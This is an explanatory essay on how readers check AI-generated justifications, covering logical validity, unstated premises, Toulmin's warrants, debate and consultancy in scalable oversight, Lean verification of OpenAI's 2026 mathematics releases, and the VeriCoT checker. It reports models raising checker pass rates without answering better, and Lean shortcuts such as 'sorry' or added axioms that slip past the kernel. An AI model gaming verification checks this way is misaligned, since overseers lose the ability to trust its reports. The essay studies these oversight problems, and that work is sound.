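# Checking AI-generated justifications: formal validity, background knowledge and warrant

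## What an argument shows by its form, and what it leaves unsaid

Checking an AI-generated justification means deciding whether the reasons an AI system gives for an answer support that answer. The justification is a text that a person or another program can read without access to the system's internal workings. Checking matters most when the reader could not have found the answer alone, as when a patient asks about two medicines or a company uses one AI model to grade the work of a stronger one.

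A reader can do part of the check using only the text, by taking the stated premises as given and asking whether the conclusion follows from them. Logicians have an exact account of this part. The rest is harder because authors rely on a lot of background knowledge that they do not state and that the reader may not share.

### Entailment, validity and soundness

Premises entail a conclusion when they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false:

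> Every bus on this route stops at the station, and the number 9 runs on this route. So the number 9 stops at the station.

An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. The premises need not be true, as an example adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* makes plain:

> All toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device.
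>
> So all toasters are time-travel devices.

A sound argument is valid and has true premises as well:

> All squares are rectangles, and all rectangles have four sides.
>
> So all squares have four sides.

A sound argument always has a true conclusion. An unsound one may have a true conclusion too, so a reader who finds a flaw in an argument has not shown that its conclusion is false. (Computer scientists who study proof protocols use "soundness" for something else, a bound on the chance that the protocol accepts a false claim. That meaning comes up in the theory of debate.)

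Most logicians hold that an argument's validity depends only on its form, which is what remains when letters replace its content words. "All A are B; no B are C; so no A are C" is valid whatever the letters stand for. This makes validity attractive to check, because the reader doesn't need to know anything about A, B or C. But a valid argument can still have a false premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example of a sound argument with the same form: all tigers are mammals, no mammals have scales, and therefore no tigers have scales. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but it is not sound, because pangolins are mammals and have scales. A reader has to think of pangolins to notice the false premise.

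Logicians also disagree about what counts as part of an argument's form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the argument that Peter is Greg's cousin because he is Greg's mother's brother's son. Anyone who understands the family words can see that the conclusion follows, without knowing who Peter is. Many philosophers still deny that the argument is deductively valid, because it depends on the meaning of "cousin" and would fail if other words took its place. One common repair is to say that the argument has an implicit premise about what cousins are. The reader then has to supply that premise, though every competent speaker knows it.

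Researchers in language processing use "entailment" more loosely than logicians do. In recognising textual entailment, also called natural-language inference, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical person who read the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. From "the minister flew home from the summit on Tuesday", most people would infer that the minister attended the summit. This does not follow logically, since she might have been in the same city for a wedding, but it is a reasonable inference given what ministers do at summits. A program that detects this kind of entailment therefore relies on background knowledge that nearly everybody shares. The definition is not useful where the typical reader knows nothing about the subject.

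### Two arguments about warfarin

Warfarin is a drug that slows the clotting of blood. Too much of it causes bleeding and too little leaves the patient at risk of clots, so doctors follow its effect with a blood test, the international normalised ratio or INR, which rises as the blood takes longer to clot. Suppose that an AI system gives a patient this advice, which can go by the name of Argument A:

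> The patient takes warfarin and has a prescription for fluconazole.
>
> So the doctor should reduce the warfarin dose.

Argument B is the same, with a different second drug:

> The patient takes warfarin and has a prescription for rifampicin.
>
> So the doctor should reduce the warfarin dose.

Fluconazole treats fungal infections, and rifampicin (called rifampin in the US) is an antibiotic. Argument A reaches the right conclusion and Argument B the wrong one because the two drugs have opposite effects on CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks down the more potent of warfarin's two mirror-image forms. The US drug regulator's warfarin label (FDA, 2026) lists fluconazole among the inhibitors of this enzyme and rifampin among its inducers. An inhibitor slows the clearance of warfarin, so more of the drug stays in the body and the INR rises, while an inducer speeds clearance and lowers the INR.

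The effects are large. UC San Diego Health's *Drug Interactions*, a dosing guide for clinicians, gives the expected change in warfarin dose as a 25–50% reduction for an extended course of fluconazole and a two- to fivefold increase for rifampin. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of eight patients whose median warfarin dose rose by 165% after they started rifampin. The sample is very small, but the result agrees with the guide. A doctor who acted on Argument B would lower the warfarin dose when the patient was about to need much more.

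Argument A is right in ordinary cases but has exceptions. For a patient taking only a single dose of fluconazole, UC San Diego Health advises skipping one dose of warfarin and mentions no lasting reduction. The FDA label gives no dosing rule for either drug. It advises clinicians to monitor the INR closely and cautions that studies of antibiotics and antifungals in general have not found consistent effects on warfarin levels in the blood. The advice in Argument B would be correct for a patient who is stopping rifampicin. In the study Vega and colleagues describe, the median warfarin dose fell by 67% over about six weeks after rifampicin treatment ended.

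None of this is in the text of either argument. Both are invalid as they stand, because the premises don't rule out a false conclusion, and they are invalid in the same way. A layperson who compares them sees the same argument with a different drug name.

### Supplying the missing premise

Logicians call an argument with at least one unstated premise an enthymeme. Most arguments outside mathematics are enthymemes, and the usual textbook advice, which Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness* repeats, is to supply whatever premise would make the argument valid. For the two warfarin arguments that is easy to do:

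> If a patient on warfarin has a prescription for this drug, the doctor should reduce the warfarin dose.

With this premise added, both arguments are valid, and a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof) would accept both. The premise is true of fluconazole, with some exceptions, and false of rifampicin, so only one argument is sound. But a reader who could not tell A from B before still cannot, because that now depends entirely on knowing which version of the premise is true.

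The author could also replace the added premise with two others: that patients need less warfarin when they take a drug that inhibits CYP2C9, and that this drug inhibits CYP2C9. The false sentence in Argument B is then "rifampicin inhibits CYP2C9", which a layperson could check on the drug label. This helps, though the reader has to trust the label. It is much less clear whether breaking up premises in this way always produces sentences that an outsider can check, and much of the disagreement about AI-generated justifications starts with that question.

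Validity is a poor test of an argument's quality. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023), in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments*, note that a strong inductive argument is not valid and that a valid argument can be worthless. For example, "Pierre and Marie Curie were both physicists, so Marie Curie was a physicist" is valid but gives nobody a reason to believe anything new. Hoffmann and Catrambone look instead for defects that any educated reader could see, whatever that reader's values and knowledge. Their example is the economist Nicholas Stern's claim that the benefits of strong early action on climate change outweigh the costs of inaction. An argument for this claim has to cover both what happens if governments act and what happens if they do not. A reader need not be an economist to see that the premises are insufficient if either half is missing. But economists disagree in good faith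 about Stern's discount rate of 1.4%, which sets how much future costs count today, and Hoffmann and Catrambone leave such assumptions to discussion among people who know the field.

An outsider can therefore check more than validity. But that does not help with warfarin, because Arguments A and B do not differ in anything else the outsider can check.

### Toulmin's scheme

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought that dividing arguments into premises and conclusions was too crude to show where the difficulty lies. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he starts with a person who makes a claim and is challenged. The challenger may ask "What have you got to go on?", and the speaker answers with facts, which Toulmin called data. If the challenger accepts the facts but asks "How do you get there?", more facts will not answer the question, since the challenger could ask the same about them. The speaker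 has to give a general rule that permits the step from data of this kind to claims of this kind. Toulmin called such a rule a "warrant" or "inference-licence". Speakers state their data but leave their warrants implicit, so the warrant is the part that a written argument is most likely to lack.

The scheme has three more parts. A qualifier, such as "presumably", marks how strongly the licence supports the claim. A rebuttal is a condition under which the licence does not apply. Backing is whatever supports the licence itself. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) presents the scheme as an exchange in which a challenger's repeated questions draw out first the data, then the licence and its exceptions, and finally the backing. The table shows Toulmin's stock example, about the nationality of a man called Harry, as Verheij (2005) sets it out, alongside Argument A.

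| Part | Harry | Argument A |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The doctor should reduce the warfarin dose |
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | The patient takes warfarin and has a prescription for fluconazole |
| Inference licence | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | A patient on warfarin who starts fluconazole generally needs less warfarin |
| Backing | Statutes and other legal provisions | Fluconazole inhibits the enzyme that clears warfarin |
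| Qualifier | Presumably | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were aliens, or he has become a naturalised American | Unless the patient will take only a single dose of fluconazole |

The text of Argument A contains only the top two rows. The same two rows for Argument B would look just as good. Its first problem is in the third row, where the licence is false and the facts about the enzyme count against it. Toulmin also remarked that somebody who accepts no licences in a field cannot rationally assess any argument in it. He meant philosophers who reject all inference from past to future, but a layperson faced with pharmacology is in much the same position because they lack knowledge of the field.

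### Warrant, and how a reader loses it

Epistemologists use "warrant" differently, to mean what entitles a person to accept a claim. The two senses are easy to confuse, so it is better to call Toulmin's rule an inference licence and keep "warrant" for the entitlement. The licence is part of the argument, but whether someone has warrant for the conclusion depends on the reader. A pharmacist who reads Argument A has warrant for its conclusion. A layperson who reads it may have none, or may have it for a different reason, such as knowing that the advice came from a pharmacist.

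New information can take warrant away, and epistemologists, following John Pollock, distinguish two ways this happens. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. If this morning's test shows that the patient's blood is clotting too readily on both drugs, that is a reason to think the dose should not be reduced. An undercutting defeater removes the support that a reason gives, without showing that the conclusion is false. Suppose the prescription only renews a course of fluconazole that the patient has been taking for months, and the clinic set the present warfarin dose during that course. Both premises of Argument A remain true, and the dose might still be too high for some other reason. But the fluconazole is no longer a reason to reduce it, because the clinic has already allowed for the drug.

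Undercutting defeaters are awkward for anyone who checks a text from outside. No sentence in the argument is false, so a search for false sentences turns up nothing, and the reader has to learn of the missing fact from somebody who knows that it matters. (Toulmin's "rebuttal" is a confusing term here, since a fact that triggers one of his exceptions often works as an undercutting defeater.)

### Debate and consultancy

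This would be a minor inconvenience if readers could always ask a pharmacist. Researchers on AI oversight worry about cases where nobody can check a system's reasons because the system knows more than anyone available. They call the supervision of such systems scalable oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that people will often be unable to judge efficiently whether a superhuman system's behaviour is desirable, or whether a justification it offers is valid. Overseers still have to decide whether to act on the system's answers, and developers want to use these judgements as rewards in training. If overseers accepted arguments like B, they would train the system to produce more of them.

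Two arrangements recur in this research, debate and consultancy. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, picks the winner. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces consultancy to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate, and points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in this situation. Experimenters often assign the consultant its answer, which may be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that this can make consultancy look artificially weak, since the consultant may have to defend an answer it would not endorse. In open consultancy, the variant that *Confirmation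 bias* (2025) examines, the consultant chooses its own side. With Argument B, a consultancy judge would have to think to ask what rifampicin does to warfarin, whereas an opponent in a debate would have a strong incentive to bring it up, and the judge would then have to decide whom to believe.

### Five views and three questions

Views differ on what Argument A is worth to a reader who knows no pharmacology. One view is that the reader can check a justification once its author has written out the premises, if necessary in a language that a proof checker can process. Another is that the support lies in knowledge no list of premises captures, so the pharmacist will always understand more about the case than they could write down. A third is that the warrant comes from the track record of whoever produced the argument. Proponents of debate hold that an argument's surviving an opponent's challenge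 gives warrant, even to a judge who could not have thought of the objections. The most sceptical view is that a persuasive argument from a stronger system is weak evidence, because such a system might have argued just as persuasively for the opposite conclusion.

These views differ on three questions, and experiments and theorems bear on all of them. The first is whether someone without the background knowledge can judge a single step. If not, writing out the premises may only give the reader more sentences to take on trust. The second is whether judges of whole debates reach the true answer. A judge might fail at isolated steps and still do well when an opponent points to the weak one, or might side with the more fluent speaker. The third is whether an opponent can find the false step in a long argument. Any pharmacist could name the one bad step in Argument B, but in an argument of several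 thousand steps, an opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say where the argument goes wrong.

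## The view that a justification can be checked once its premises are written out

To accept the advice in Argument A, a reader has to accept that its premises are true and that its conclusion follows from them. Ordinary prose doesn't separate these two claims, and a fluent writer can keep a reader from noticing a gap in either. Supporters of formal checking propose that the author write out every premise in a language with exact rules and that a program check whether the conclusion follows. The reader would then have to judge only whether the premises are true.

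Checking by program is especially attractive for overseeing AI systems, because the result does not depend on who wrote the text or how persuasive it is. The reader doesn't need to follow the steps either. Checking a formal proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a simple program can check the work of a system far more capable than its user. In training, developers can use a proof checker to reward a model only when its steps follow logically, instead of rewarding whatever persuades human readers.

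### What Lean verifies

Mathematicians have taken the idea furthest, partly because their own methods of checking were becoming inadequate. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, filled hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (2026), referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

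Proof assistants are programs that check formal proofs. One is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof by checking the program's type. Other software, including an AI model, may help to find a proof, but the proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. The user therefore has to trust little besides the kernel.

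noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, describes ways around the kernel. An author can write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and Lean will accept everything that builds on the gap. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean takes as given, and a bad enough axiom makes anything provable. A command called native_decide uses the compiler for part of the check, which adds to the code that a user has to trust. All of these are easy to find with a text search. The post concerns ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. According to noze, the ten main files contain none of these shortcuts and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

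A text search can't find a mismatch between the formal statement and the informal one. The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, so somebody has to decide whether that statement means what the theorem's title means. For example, proving in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even requires a definition of "even". Suppose the author mistakenly writes a definition that covers only multiples of four. The sum of two multiples of four is a multiple of four, so the kernel accepts the proof. The theorem is true and has the right name, but it is not about even numbers in general.

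On the Lean developers' public leaderboard for AI systems, a program verifies the solutions, but new problems go through a careful review before they join the benchmark.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A much larger test came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI put results from an unreleased model into a public repository. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean formalisations alongside the papers. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI cautioned that some of the results without a formalisation could contain errors. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at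 42% and added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal problem statements matched the original ones.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problem, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

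Formal checking helps here. A kernel catches a wrong sign in an essential step because the next line no longer follows. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the proofs without Lean verification, which are more than half. Human readers will take a long time to get through those. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on a favourite problem. A kernel can check a proof that no human can read, which is an advantage when most of the prose is this hard to follow.

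Even when a result comes with Lean code, the code may not state the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quotes a count from the Xena Project, a blog about mathematics in Lean. Around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code had this problem. (The 290 includes theorems with partial code, so it is not comparable with the 42%.) One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is a different result, a corollary in the same paper that the Xena Project calls impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases. But Lean does not flag the mismatch, so a reader who assumed that a paper's Lean file verified its main theorem would be wrong in about one case in eight.

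Something similar happened with the most prominent result, the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September. The problem concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to produce the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then compared the Lean proof with the proof in the paper and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why may be studying an argument that no program has checked.

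The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about the statement being proved. OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, and gave a 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. When the committee released the Lean code, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result is a "weak existence" proof. The official description of the prize problem excludes such proofs unless they come with further facts about the theory, and Woit finds none in the release. Woit is a hostile critic, and by his own account, press coverage says the committee endorses the result. But his objection concerns what "exists" has to mean, not any step of the proof, and only people who know the field can argue about that.

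The case for formal checking remains strong despite all three mismatches. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the 1,147 pages and concentrate on the definitions and the statement, which are usually far shorter. But checking them takes expertise. A layperson cannot tell weak existence from the kind the prize requires, just as they cannot tell Argument A from Argument B.

### Checking reasoning in ordinary language

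Mathematics is also a favourable case, because mathematicians agree on most definitions and have already written a large library of them in Lean. Nobody has done this for medicine or tax law, so a system that checks arguments in those fields has to produce the formal version as it goes. In practice, a language model writes it.

VeriCoT is one such system. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply it to chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes out before its answer. The system keeps a list of established statements, which is empty at the start, and treats each step of the chain as follows:

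1. A language model translates the step into a formula of first-order logic. If it fails after several attempts, the system marks the step as untranslatable.
2. A solver called Z3 tests whether the established statements contradict the formula. If they do, the system records a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether the established statements entail the formula, by searching for a counterexample. If none exists, the step follows and joins the list.
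4. If the statements neither entail nor contradict the formula, the language model proposes premises that would close the gap. It may take them from the question, a source document or common sense. The system discards any that conflict with the list and tests the step again. If the step still does not follow, the system marks it as ungrounded.

A chain passes if every step follows. The user then gets the list of premises, each with its source. A second call to a language model can optionally check whether the premises are acceptable.

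In the worked example, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The first step of the chain restates the facts about Charlie, which VeriCoT finds in the question. The second step is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from his year of birth alone, so the model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The third step is the rule that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The solver confirms that this rule follows from a broader one in the source document, which covers children under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows without further premises.

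Feng and colleagues remark that if the chain had put Charlie at "at most 15", the premise about ages would have contradicted it, but the formulas they print don't produce a contradiction. An age of at most 15 is compatible with an age of at most 18, so the solver would find neither contradiction nor entailment, and the system would look for another premise. This small slip shows how easily an English description can fail to match the formula it describes, even when the people who wrote the description also built the system.

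The VeriCoT paper reports tests of the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has small logic puzzles that state all their facts and rules. SARA asks about US tax law. BioASQ asks about biomedicine and provides abstracts of research papers as context. The table gives the share of chains that passed and how often the final answer was right. The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's figures.

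| Questions | Chains that passed | All answers right | Right among chains that passed | Right among chains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |

On the logic puzzles, answers are right 94% of the time when their chains pass and 61% of the time when they do not. On biomedical questions the gap is only four points, so a pass gives a reader hardly any more reason to believe the answer. This is probably because the puzzles contain everything the proof needs, while a biomedical argument depends on premises that the model has to supply, and a solver cannot check whether they are true.

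When Feng and colleagues switched off the step that proposes premises, only 3.3% of reasoning chains passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA, so almost none followed from what was already written. Even with the proposed premises, most chains failed. The most common failure was an ungrounded step, one that sounds plausible but for which the system could find no sufficient premise.

A language model rated the premises that VeriCoT did find. On SARA it accepted 93.5% of the premises that came from the source text and 83.9% of those from common sense; on BioASQ the figures were 87.3% and 93.0%. A proof needs all its premises to be acceptable. If each had a 90% chance of being acceptable and the errors were independent, a proof with five premises would have a 59% chance of being free of bad ones. A language model's rating is also not equivalent to a pharmacologist's or a tax lawyer's.

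Some evidence suggests that a model can get better at writing chains that pass the checker without getting much better at answering the questions. When Feng and colleagues showed a model its errors and let it revise, the pass rate rose from 45% to 60% on ProofWriter, from 25% to 33% on BioASQ and from 15% to 25% on SARA. The share of right answers changed by less than two points on each, and fell on ProofWriter. Training a smaller model on chains that had passed worked better, and its accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 47.5% to 51.8% after a further round of training that rewarded passes over failures.

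Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove that the formal version of a chain follows from the premises it lists, but cannot guarantee that the formal version is faithful to the text or that the premises are true. It also doesn't establish whether the stated steps produced the answer. A newer model would surely translate better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the premises would still need to be checked even if the translation were perfect.

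### Recovering the unstated premises

Computer scientists were trying to recover unstated premises well before VeriCoT, and their early results show the need for care in measuring success. In 2018 Ivan Habernal and colleagues published the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, or ARCT. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidates for the unstated premise, and the program has to choose the one that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that comment sections have not failed, and the reason is that "they add a lot to the piece and I look forward to reading comments". The right premise is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work, and the wrong one is that they always distract the reader from work.

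Language models soon scored close to humans. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed that the models did so by using cues in the wording of the candidate premises, especially the word "not", rather than by connecting the reason to the claim. Niven and Kao added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that each cue appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. The models' accuracy fell to chance, which meant that their earlier high scores were almost no evidence that they understood the role of the missing premise.

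More recent work requires a proof instead of a choice. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026; a different Feng from VeriCoT's) gives a language model, DeepSeek v3.2, the stated premise and the claim, and the model writes one, two or three short sentences that lead from one to the other. A parser turns every sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and another program turns each graph into a formula in propositional logic. Finally, a solver tests whether the premises entail the claim by checking whether they are inconsistent with its negation.

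Strict logical entailment would hardly ever hold here because people use different words for the same thing, so Feng and Hunter loosen it. Their program compares pieces of the premise and the claim by similarity of meaning, and treats two pieces as identical if they are close enough. "Tiger walking" and "tiger moving" score 0.85 on a scale where 1 is identical, so with a threshold of 0.6 the solver treats them as the same fact. Another language model flags pairs that conflict, such as a tiger walking and a tiger sleeping. In simple cases, a claim "follows" if each piece of it has a near match somewhere in the premises, which is a much weaker requirement than strict logical entailment.

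They tested the pipeline on ARCT and on ANLI, a set of short stories with a gap in the middle. In one story Jane teaches piano, and then she spends the morning with coffee and a book. The missing premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day. For 250 items from each set in which the claim should follow, this is how often the pipeline found that it did:

| Premise added | ARCT | ANLI |
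|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One generated sentence | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Three generated sentences | 56.0% | 71.6% |

Feng and Hunter take the rise as evidence that more intermediate steps help, and the generated sentences clearly have an effect that the dataset's own premises do not. But in the top row, where no premise was added, the pipeline found that the end of the story followed from its beginning in half of the ANLI items. This is odd, because the task is built on the end not following from the beginning. Longer chains also give the program more pieces to match, which alone may explain some of the rise. Since the table covers only items where "it follows" is the right answer, a program that always gave that answer would score 100%.

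A separate test included items where the claim should not follow. Feng and Hunter report F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's answers of one kind that are right with the share of true cases of that kind it finds. With the datasets' own premises, the best score for detecting that a claim does not follow was 0.67 on both sets. A program that always answered "does not follow" would get the same score, because the claim did not follow in half of the items. Generated premises raised the score to between 0.70 and 0.75 at the best-performing threshold. The pipeline can tell good bridging premises from bad ones to some extent, but not reliably enough to act on.

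A follow-up paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), changes the language model's input. The model receives the premise and the claim, along with whether the premise supports or contradicts the claim, and writes the sentences that connect them. For example, given that landfills produce odour and that this supports the claim that they are a bad way to handle rubbish, it wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. The rest of the pipeline then had to recover whether the relation was support, contradiction or neither for 420 pairs from a collection of short argumentative texts. It was right 42.6% of the time without added premises, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because the generator had already been given the relation for the pairs it wrote premises for, these figures measure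 how well the translation into logic preserved that relation. That is a reasonable aim for Feng and Hunter, who want to reconstruct arguments whose structure somebody has already worked out, but it does not test whether an argument is good.

### What happens to Argument B

Suppose a user gives this second pipeline Argument B, the mistaken advice about rifampicin, and labels the relation as support. A model that follows its instructions will write something like "rifampicin slows the breakdown of warfarin" and "patients who break down warfarin slowly need a lower dose". The conclusion follows from these premises. If the user changes the label to contradiction, the model can write that rifampicin speeds the breakdown of warfarin, which happens to be true. The premises then count against the claim, and the logic is as good as it was for support.

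VeriCoT works without a label, but it faces the same difficulty. The conclusion of Argument B does not follow from the stated premises, so the system prompts a model for a premise that would make it follow. "Rifampicin inhibits CYP2C9" is consistent with the listed premises, and with a general rule about inhibitors it completes the proof. The consistency test might miss this false premise even if the list already contained the true sentence "rifampicin induces CYP2C9". A solver treats "inhibits" and "induces" as unrelated symbols, so it finds no contradiction unless someone adds the premise that no drug does both to the same enzyme.

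A well-informed model might not generate the false premise, and VeriCoT's optional judge might reject it. In both cases the protection would come entirely from a language model's knowledge of pharmacology, which the user wanted to avoid relying on, and not from the solver. Fixing a bug would not solve this problem, because a generator whose task is to find premises that complete the proof will tend to find them whether or not they are true.

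### Looking the premise up

Defenders of formal checking can accept all this and still argue that the reader is better off, because the false premise in Argument B is now written out, so a layperson can check it against the drug label. VeriCoT's records would also help. If the user had supplied the label as a source document, the judge would have had to find the premise in it, which is much easier than deciding whether the whole argument is right.

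Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) build a tool around this idea in *GroundWork*. It breaks documents into the parts of Toulmin's scheme and records the source of each part. The language model can propose an inference licence or a rebuttal, which joins the argument only if a person accepts it. The user can mark a licence as questioned without marking the evidence. Four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, tried the tool. They distinguished the role of a piece of evidence in an argument from its credibility, which for them depended on things such as its authority and how recent it was. A tool can display the role of evidence, but an expert still has to judge how credible it is.

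Looking things up also takes time, and automatic systems produce a lot to look up. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, include a step that generates implicit premises, and they caution that it may add trivial ones that somebody then has to filter out. They also regard formal frameworks for argument as poorly suited to judging whether a single premise is plausible, because that often takes common sense and knowledge of the context. (And a reader who insists on a written premise for every step, including the step from the premises to the conclusion, will never finish, as Lewis Carroll pointed out.)

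The reply works for warfarin because pharmacologists have already settled the question and recorded the answer where patients can find it. It works less well the further a claim is from settled knowledge. A reader could not have learned from any label or textbook whether Lech's conjecture was true. Economists who look up Stern's discount rate will find that other economists reject it. Scalable oversight mostly concerns claims like these, where the AI system may have information that no document contains.

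Looking up the premises can also reveal only false premises, not missing facts. It would not reveal, for example, that the patient in Argument A is renewing a course of fluconazole that the clinic has already allowed for. Adding this fact to the premises would not change the solver's result either, because in classical logic a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. To block the conclusion, somebody would have had to know enough about warfarin to think of the exception, and the author would have had to write it into the rule from the start, so that it says a patient who starts fluconazole needs less warfarin unless the present dose already takes the drug into account. The conclusion would then follow only with a further premise that the present dose does not take the drug into account, which the reader could check with the clinic.

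## The view that the support lies in knowledge no list of premises captures

A pharmacist who accepts Argument A can say why, and will probably mention the liver enzyme and two or three exceptions. Supporters of formal checking see these answers as the premises the author left out. Others think the answers are only a sample of what the pharmacist knows, and that a reader who wrote them all down would still be missing most of the support for the advice. The arguments for this view come from logic, the philosophy of language and machine learning, and some show much less than others.

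### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, is a comic dialogue about a short argument from Euclid. The premises are that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept it.

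Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant a further premise, C: if the first two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written C in his notebook. But the Tortoise could accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion, unless he also grants D: if the first two premises and C are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles then needs E for the same reason. Some months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

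In their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that the dialogue drew no response in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had replied at once to a puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic and still disagree about it. The Fandom wiki page *What the tortoise said to achilles* mentions a 1999 survey by Isashiki Takahiro, who concluded that all previous attempts had failed and offered a new one.

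It is fairly safe to conclude that a rule of inference is not just another premise. Someone who has the premises "if p then q" and "p" still has to infer "q", and adding a premise that the inference is permitted does not remove that step. Proof checkers avoid the regress because their programmers build the rules in. Lean's kernel, for example, applies its rules without needing a further premise to permit it.

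Carroll's regress has little bearing on missing factual premises. The Tortoise already knows everything relevant about the triangle, so he learns nothing new from C. A layperson reading Argument B lacks a fact about rifampicin, and learning it changes what they ought to conclude. A checker also needs few built-in rules. Some textbook systems of propositional logic have only one, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", and state everything else as axioms. The regress therefore shows that an argument needs more than a list of premises, but it doesn't show that any particular piece of pharmacological knowledge has to be left off the list.

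The philosopher Peter Winch drew a broader lesson from Carroll's dialogue. In the passages that Fandom quotes, he argues that learning to infer is learning to do something, and that no set of explicit rules can sum up a human activity. A drug-interaction example gives this some support. The rule that a patient who starts fluconazole needs less warfarin doesn't settle whether a patient who forgot the tablets for a week and then resumed has "started". A second rule could settle that case, but someone would have to interpret that rule too. Carroll's dialogue doesn't establish Winch's point, because the Tortoise understands every word. The point matters for checking a justification only when competent people would disagree about how to apply a rule, or when the reader doesn't know how they would apply it.

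### Inferences that are good because of their content

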